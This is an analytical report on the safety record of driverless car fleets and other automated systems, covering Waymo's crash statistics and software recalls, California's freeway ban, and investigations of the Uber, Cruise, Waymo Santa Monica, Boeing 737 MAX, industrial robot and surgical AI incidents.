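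The exit also has to start in time. In the braking example, every extra tenth of a second before the brakes respond adds 1.5 metres to the stopping distance. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording how long a withdrawal of permission takes to reach the actuator, and testing the machine by withdrawing permission at random points while it works. If a robot exited safely in all of 300 such tests, the rule of three would support a claim that it fails in less than 1 percent of withdrawals. Rare moments, such as when a worker is standing under the ladle, would need separate tests.

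## What driverless fleets show about scale

Driverless taxis put thousands of copies of the same software on public roads. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A recall in May 2025 covered 1,212 Waymo vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Eighteen months later, Rivers reported two recalls that each covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars. Waymo recalled all or nearly all of its driverless cars five times in the twelve months to November 2026, although they crash far less often per mile than human drivers do.

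### Crash rates against human drivers

The main peer-reviewed evidence comes from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. "Rider-only" means that nobody sat at the wheel. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the US government, and the mileage from Waymo. For the human side, they used crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same places and on the same types of road. They counted a vehicle that crashed whether or not it was at fault. The comparison is then:

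reduction = 1 − (fleet's crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' crashes per mile)

If human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet has 0.8, the reduction is 80 percent. That is roughly what the study found for crashes with any reported injury. The results for particular kinds of crash varied in size and certainty:

| Kind of crash | Reduction | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
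| Serious injury or death, all crashes | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Any injury, collisions between vehicles at junctions | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag inflated, collisions between vehicles at junctions | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 92 percent, and those involving cyclists by 82 percent. Serious-injury crashes are rare, so the interval for them is wide, and a few more or fewer would have changed the result a lot. Waymo has since claimed larger reductions in serious-injury crashes, including 91 percent, reported in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, and later 92 percent.

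All of these figures come from Waymo or its employees. Outsiders can check the crash reports, but they have to trust the company on the mileage. The human figures also need adjusting for unreported crashes. If the rate of 4 per million miles includes an allowance for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reported, removing it would lower the human rate to 2.7 and shrink the fleet's advantage from 80 to about 71 percent. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the allowance, but no reasonable allowance would reverse it.

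The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, since the average includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, accounts for the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Nobody has made an equally good comparison with drivers who are always sober and alert.

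Deaths are too rare to compare yet. At the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, 56.7 million miles would average 0.6 deaths, so a fleet no safer than people would have a better-than-even chance of causing none. Even the 170 million miles mentioned earlier are fewer than Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million. The peer-reviewed study also covers driving only up to January 2025, before Waymo offered freeway rides. It is good evidence about city streets but does not cover the freeway problems described below.

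A growing fleet can be involved in more crashes overall even as its crash rate falls. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), but the newspaper's analysis of federal data shows that crashes per million miles fell.

### What companies have to report

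Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. They must report the more serious crashes by a short deadline and lesser ones monthly. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

The national count of crashes fell from 118 in January 2026 to 88 in February and 31 in March, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drove, so nobody can tell from these counts whether the cars were getting safer.

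The order also covers only crashes. A car that drives past a school bus while children are boarding, or through a row of cones into a closed lane, does not appear in the data unless it hits something. Most of what is known about shared flaws in these fleets therefore comes from recall filings, videos and police citations. California expanded the use of citations with new rules on 28 April 2026, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* explains that police can now cite a driverless car for a moving violation. A fine of a few hundred dollars matters little to a large company, but each citation records a dangerous act that did no harm.

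Waymo's recalls since December 2025 all concern software:

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars could do | First remedy | Similar incidents afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drive past a stopped school bus | New software | Yes |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down but not stop for deep water | Limits on where and when the cars drive | Yes |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drive into freeway construction zones | New software and better information about closures | Yes |
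| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving | No freeway driving | Too early to tell |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Set off again after losing sight of a police officer's signal | New software | None reported |

### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on too soon. The company explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car off to clear the road.

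Neither feature was unreasonable by itself, but the combination was dangerous. Perrow called this kind of unplanned interaction complex. Waymo does not say in the filing whether the new prediction method was a learned model, and two hand-written rules could have conflicted in the same way.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone.

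The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district wrote that five occurred after Waymo sent it a reassuring letter on 5 November, School Bus Fleet reported. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company announced the recall but declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, because it believed the fixes were sufficient.

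On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin had a different kind of failure. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The software had correctly stopped and requested help, but the worker made the error, so an update that only trained the car to wait would not have prevented this.

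Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall, and the fleet may have been no worse than local drivers. But each of those drivers made a separate choice, whereas the August release gave about 3,000 cars the same flaw within weeks.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" to find out whether the update had worked. The regulator says most of the incidents came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. The total number of incidents is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes.

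The fact that most of the violations came after the update is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two periods differ in length. The flaw was widespread for about two months before the update, and nearly twelve months passed between the update and the query. With the same number of cars, the update could have cut monthly violations by 80 percent and most of the total would still have come afterwards. But if the violations ended in March, when the citations did, the update cut the monthly rate by at most slightly more than half in the months before that.

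### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed. A better camera would not have helped, because the software had no adequate rule for responding to the water it detected, at least on faster roads.

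Waymo acted the same day, but it did not yet have a permanent repair. It changed its maps and weather rules to keep the cars off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was high. This restricted where and when the cars could drive, but left the way they behaved in floodwater to be fixed later. Such a restriction works only if the company can predict where the water will be. In May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company suspended service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, as the Dallas Observer reported. Cars in the other five cities had not stopped in floodwater that day, but they ran the same software.

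### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway recalls are the clearest examples of failures that come in groups. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 entries into construction zones. One car drove past a ramp closure sign in Phoenix on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

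If 13 unrelated events fell at random over those 38 days, the chance that seven or more would land on one day is about 1 in 2 million. A shared cause explains the cluster easily. Cars with the same software came to the same kind of closure and made the same mistake, one after another. Similarly, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck a few minutes apart in December 2023.

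Waymo says some cars entered the construction zones because they failed to recognise them, and others because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school-bus flaw, since in both cases the car prioritised a sensible aim over one that should have come first.

The company restricted freeway driving in April, took measures to improve the cars' response to closures, and then lifted the restriction. It stopped freeway driving again after 18 May. New software reached all the cars between 16 and 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car down if it might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

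The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November in the recall filing, and three more on 9 November. Waymo's remedy so far is to keep every car off the freeways.

The other November recall followed a collision on 8 May. A Waymo car had stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. The software update for this took from mid-September to 6 November.

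### California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports the two incidents that led to the order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

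Waymo responded that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV pointed out that workers and equipment are present in these zones and said the cars had kept entering them despite corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Eleven entries without a collision show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the collision risk is below about 24 percent per entry. The real risk could be 1 percent or 20 percent, and a car at freeway speed can easily kill a person on foot. It was therefore reasonable for the DMV not to wait for an injury before acting.

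Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It still serves surface streets and may test on freeways outside California with human safety drivers, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problems, and on 20 November the company was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. By early December there were no reports that the DMV had lifted the ban.

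### Cars that stop together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo (2025) reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat a junction with dead lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that this was right. The cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. The earlier control-room calculation describes this kind of surge.

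The figure of 7,000 successful crossings is hard to interpret without knowing how many cars got stuck and for how long. But Waymo's explanation is plausible. The company acknowledges that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. A check that takes a few seconds of one worker's time is manageable for a fleet of 50 cars but can block a city's streets when the fleet grows to a thousand.

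The company's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed lights more decisively. This should reduce the queue, but it also removes a human check, so the driving software has to be good enough without it.

Other shared failures have also stopped driverless cars. In June 2022, nearly 60 cars belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, lost contact with a company server over about 90 minutes (Marshall, 2022, *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco*). In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the North Beach district, and the company blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival. In each case, the cars all depended on the same server, wireless network or room of staff, and nothing suggests that they misread the road.

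A stopped car is usually safe for its passengers, but other people may need the road. Video from Austin shows a Waymo car blocking an ambulance near the scene of a mass shooting on 1 March 2026, according to the Dallas Observer. California's new rules require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and let local officials keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency. Closing an area in advance is the more dependable measure in a surge because it needs no remote staff. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also asks companies how they will protect riders. In August, the CPUC (2026) approved an updated Waymo safety plan that says more about what happens to riders during operational disruptions.

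### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla began carrying passengers in its two-seat Cybercab in Austin in September 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation a day later, the Los Angeles Times reported. Federal data published on 16 November list eight Cybercab crashes, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, all at less than 5 mph and without injuries. In the other four, a person was supervising the software in a test car with a steering wheel. One of those cars hit another vehicle at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia.

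These numbers do not allow a comparison with Waymo. Four crashes would be a rate of 40 per million miles if the driverless Cybercabs had covered 100,000 miles, but only 4 per million if they had covered a million. The supervised crashes, like Avride's, reflect the performance of the software and the person together. Tesla withheld the descriptions of the four crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders cannot tell whether the crashes share a cause. Four redacted reports are too little evidence for Soha's conclusion that high speed is Tesla's greatest technical obstacle.

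### Safer per mile, with a flaw in every car

In its recall filings, Waymo estimates that 100 percent of the vehicles have the defect, but the cars seldom meet the conditions that trigger it.

If the fleet drove half a million miles a day in the 40 days to 9 November, its eleven closed-lane incidents averaged one every 1.8 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 150 years to drive that far. A human driver with the same weakness would probably never have such an incident, but the fleet had one every three or four days on average.

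If one in ten of these incidents injured someone, which is a pessimistic assumption, the fleet's injury rate in the earlier example would rise from 0.8 to about 0.86 per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 80 percent to 79 percent. Almost nobody would notice this change in the statistics, but an injury crash would happen in a closed lane about every five weeks, and road workers would be among the most likely victims.

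An average over all miles cannot show whether everyone is safer. Pedestrians crossing at junctions benefit from cars that pay constant attention, but road workers behind cones and children getting off school buses may face a risk that hardly existed before. To check for this, a regulator would need separate rates for each situation, such as violations per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus, and the same rates for human drivers. The federal reporting order does not provide these figures.

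The crash comparison still matters. If the reductions are real, taking the whole fleet off the road because of the closed-lane flaw would probably lead to more injuries, since many passengers would travel in cars with human drivers instead. California's order avoids this by stopping only freeway driving, where the flaw is dangerous and the favourable evidence is most limited.

### How updates spread flaws and repairs

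The school-bus flaw and its repair both reached the cars in software releases. Most of the fleet received the August release about four weeks after it was dated, so some cars probably had it earlier. If so, running it on those cars first did not expose the flaw, because the first known event came after the wider release.

That is not surprising, since the fleet received only 12 citations in about 50 days. If 1 percent of the cars had tried the release for a month, there would have been roughly a 7 percent chance of even one citation among them. Waymo's own monitoring also catches violations that the police miss, so the odds of finding the flaw would have been better than that. But a trial large enough to find it reliably would have exposed much of the fleet to it. Simulating encounters with school buses before the release would have had a better chance of finding the flaw, if anyone had thought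 that a change in prediction might affect those encounters.

Waymo also released the repair in stages, over 12 days. This caution carries a risk too, because cars still waiting for the update keep the old flaw. The last of the 12 citations came on 14 November, three days before the update was complete. Sending the repair to every car at once would have ended the wait but risked spreading a new mistake.

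Restricting where the cars drive is faster than changing their software and needs less testing. Waymo limited driving near likely floods on the day of the San Antonio incident, and stopped freeway driving a day after seven cars entered the closed lanes. It can do this because it owns the cars and controls where they go, whereas manufacturers that sell cars to the public often cannot. Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder. Waymo lifted its restriction for construction zones twice in 2026, once after the April measures and once after the June software, and both times its cars drove into closed lanes again.

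## Accident investigations where people were hurt

Fleet records give rates but rarely the reason a particular person got hurt. After a serious accident, investigators can examine the machine's logs, which for a driverless car show what the software detected and commanded each fraction of a second. They can then work out whether a learned component made an error, a written rule caused harm, or a company had removed a safeguard.

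### Uber, Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was in the driver's seat. The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not regulate. The car's data gave this sequence:

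| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Assumed she was stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | The same |
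| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0 | 39 mph | | Hit her |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, when she was about 107 metres away. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement. She was crossing the road the whole time.

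Classifiers of this kind are normally learned from data, so the changing labels were probably errors by a learned component. Discarding her earlier positions was an ordinary design decision. If the software had kept them, it could have predicted her path without classifying her correctly. The designers also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people.

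The one-second delay was also a written rule. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software suppressed braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

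By a rough calculation, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, without the delay, would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because another rule limited how quickly the braking force could build up. The car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. To stop completely within the original limits, the car had to start braking about 2 seconds before it reached her, by which time it had been tracking her for more than 3 seconds.

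The car already had a conventional safeguard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but the result is strong enough to make the missing safeguard important. Uber fixed both the radar interference and the command conflict before it resumed testing.

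The operator was supposed to be the remaining safeguard. She looked down at the centre console 23 times in the last three minutes before impact, while her phone was streaming a television show. Her last glance down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control 3 seconds after the software alerted her to a routine disengagement, which is close to the average in takeover experiments.

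The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman who was hit or reduce the impact. It also called long visual distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, so the company had reason to expect her attention to weaken.

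Uber had done little about that risk. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked the video, usually after someone reported a problem. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The testing division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB counted these organisational failings as contributing causes, along with weak state oversight and the woman's decision to cross where she did.

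### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The taxi hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. Then it pulled over with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

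Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent:

| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.9 s before | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk as the taxi accelerates towards it |
| 4.7 s before | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in the Nissan's lane |
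| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 0.78 s before | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0.25 s before | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s after | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s after | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 s after | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

A learned component correctly predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the taxi's lane before the taxi arrived. But the taxi more than doubled its speed while she was still in the lane, and Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. The software also had enough information to predict the first collision, because almost 2 seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths it had predicted for the two were consistent with a crash. However, it did not check for possible collisions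 between other road users.

After the Nissan hit her, the taxi's software kept losing track of her. It braked half a second after she entered the lane, because it detected something in the road ahead. Exponent calculated that braking at the moment she entered would have prevented the second collision. Few human drivers could react within half a second, so this was a chance for a machine's speed to protect someone, but the software reacted too slowly.

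The car's next error led it to drag the pedestrian after the collision. The car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar, and the software mistook the collision for an impact to the side of the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also misjudged its own position, and that these errors led it to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

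Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor scrape, because a car that stays in the road can cause another crash. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. In this accident, the safest choice was to stay where the car had already stopped.

The taxi waited only a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have needed at least a remote worker's approval to move after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably hit. Waiting for approval would have blocked a traffic lane for a while, but it would also have given the staff time to look at the side camera, which showed the pedestrian's legs throughout.

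A much simpler check eventually stopped the car. One wheel spun because the woman's body was resisting the motion. The software detected the wheel slip and switched to a restricted mode, which ended the drive without the software recognising that anyone was there. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so under the car standards this was mostly harm without a malfunction. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

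According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, Cruise's staff also did not point out the dragging in their initial meetings with regulators. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met officials the day after the accident. Cruise planned to show the officials a full video and expected them to ask questions, but in three of that day's meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly.

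This delayed scrutiny of a design that other cars shared, though it did not injure the pedestrian. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the accident. Until regulators understood the pullover, they could not properly judge whether the rest of the fleet should stay on the road.

The commissioned reports have limits. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. They also left the safety of Cruise's engineering and operations outside their scope. The published timings are still valuable because they support criticisms that the reports did not develop.

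### Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old got out of a car queuing near a school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried across the road between two vehicles. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

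Waymo says its car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and slowed to less than 6 mph before contact. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes the company's claim that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy at impact that it would have had with a human driver. The 14 mph estimate comes from Waymo's own model, which the company describes as peer-reviewed.

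The comparison also puts the human driver in the same situation, presumably at the same 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a line of cars outside a school. With constant braking, the distance a car needs to stop is proportional to the square of its speed. A car that can slow from 17 mph to 6 in a certain distance can therefore stop completely in that distance from:

√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

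At 15 mph, the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached the child. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The car could have sped up from 15 to 17 mph within those 40 feet, so its speed at the crash does not show whether it had obeyed the 15 mph limit.

In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the car was careful enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, including whether it kept to the posted speed limits. It is also examining what happened after the impact. On the evidence so far, Waymo handled the aftermath better than Cruise had. The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane while a remote worker called the emergency services, and it moved to the kerb only after the worker gave it directions.

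The NTSB was still determining the probable cause when it released its preliminary account on 3 March. The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's investigation in November but did not report a result. Waymo's account of the braking is plausible, but its scope is narrower than the question the regulator is investigating.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Automated decisions can cause much of this harm without AI, as two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS, which followed fixed rules.

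MCAS was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. It did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Although the aircraft had two sensors for measuring the angle, MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS commanded the nose down even in normal flight:

1. It turned the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second for up to about 9 seconds, a total of 2.5 degrees.
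2. The pilots could interrupt it and reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels.
3. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again if the sensor still read too high.

On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that the captain had repeatedly countered the nose-down commands before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely.

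The Ethiopian pilots switched the motor off too, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Investigators disagree about why the sensor failed, but they agree that its false readings activated MCAS.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a US House of Representatives committee reports that federal guidance assumed 4 seconds, while one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than 10 in a simulator. MCAS could turn the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees in 4 seconds and finish the full movement in 10.

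The NTSB examined the assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement, but not the faulty sensor that could cause it. In the accidents, the false sensor reading also made the speed and altitude displays disagree and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. The pilots had to identify one problem among several alerts.

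Because Boeing expected pilots to deal with an unwanted activation, it also classed the hazard as less than catastrophic, which made a single sensor acceptable. The car standard ISO 26262 similarly uses a controllability score, so an optimistic estimate of human reactions can lower the requirements for the machine.

Boeing's redesign compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. It also allows only one activation each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and limits the stabilizer's movement so that pilots can overcome it with the control column. These were conventional remedies that engineers could have specified before the first flight, and none required better prediction of the outside world.

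### Industrial robots

Injury records for industrial robots mostly describe machines that repeat a fixed program. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. In 78 percent of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these accidents happened during maintenance. A person working on a robot inside a safety fence is in danger if the robot starts to move, however well its program works. The main protections are cutting and locking off the power and preventing the robot from restarting.

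Less serious injuries have a similar pattern. *Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe-injury reports to the US workplace-safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these accidents, which mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mainly caused fractures of the legs and feet. The total is a minimum because the reports cover only some US states and only injuries above a severity threshold.

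Some robot accidents involve errors of perception. In November 2023, the BBC reported in *Man crushed to death by robot in South Korea* that a robot handling boxes of vegetables had killed a worker who was inspecting it, apparently because it failed to distinguish him from a box. This resembles the National Academies' example of a robot that treats a worker as an object to move, but the news report does not establish whether the robot used a learned model or a conventional sensor.

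If robots that learn become common, these records will be a poor guide to their risks. Fences and power lockouts work because the robot stays in a known place and people enter it for known reasons. A robot that moves freely among workers has to detect them, and the existing data include few such robots.

### AI-assisted surgical tools

Surgical AI mostly advises, but a surgeon may act on the advice within seconds. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (Reuters, 2026) examined reports about TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during operations inside the head. Before the manufacturer added AI to TruDi in 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events.

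At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to these reports. In most cases, the TruDi system allegedly showed the wrong position for an instrument. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. The company that now owns TruDi said the reports showed only that the system was in use when something went wrong.

The company is right that an adverse-event report does not establish cause, and the FDA gives the same warning about its database. Manufacturers have to report events that a device may have contributed to, often before anyone has investigated. The surgeon may have made a mistake unrelated to the device, or the patient's anatomy may have been unusual. An instrument's position can also be wrong because the equipment moved, even if the AI made no error.

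Some injuries would happen with any equipment. Suppose surgeons used a navigation system in 50,000 operations of a kind that seriously injures about one patient in 1,000, whatever tools the surgeon uses. About 50 patients would be seriously injured in those operations even if the system never contributed to an injury. Ten injury reports could therefore mean that the system was harmless, or that it was harmful and most injuries went unreported.

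The increase in reports after 2021 is a reason to investigate, but sales may have grown, and lawsuits or publicity can encourage reporting. To find out whether the AI made the system worse, researchers would need the number of operations before and after the change, comparable patients, and logs of both the displayed and true positions.

Recalls are somewhat firmer evidence of defects. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised were recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall shows that a product had a problem worth correcting, although the problem may have been in ordinary software and may have hurt nobody.

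### Mechanism, frequency and the decisive factor

A good investigation can establish a mechanism from a single accident. The logs from Uber's crash in Tempe showed that the software discarded a pedestrian's history whenever it reclassified her. The fleet's earlier record gave little sign of this. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and most of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents had involved another vehicle hitting the test car.

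The same crash is very weak evidence of how often such deaths would occur. If a fleet has one fatal crash over some distance, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average number of fatal crashes over that distance runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower. Investigators also choose cases because someone got hurt, so they seldom see the occasions when the same flaw did no harm.

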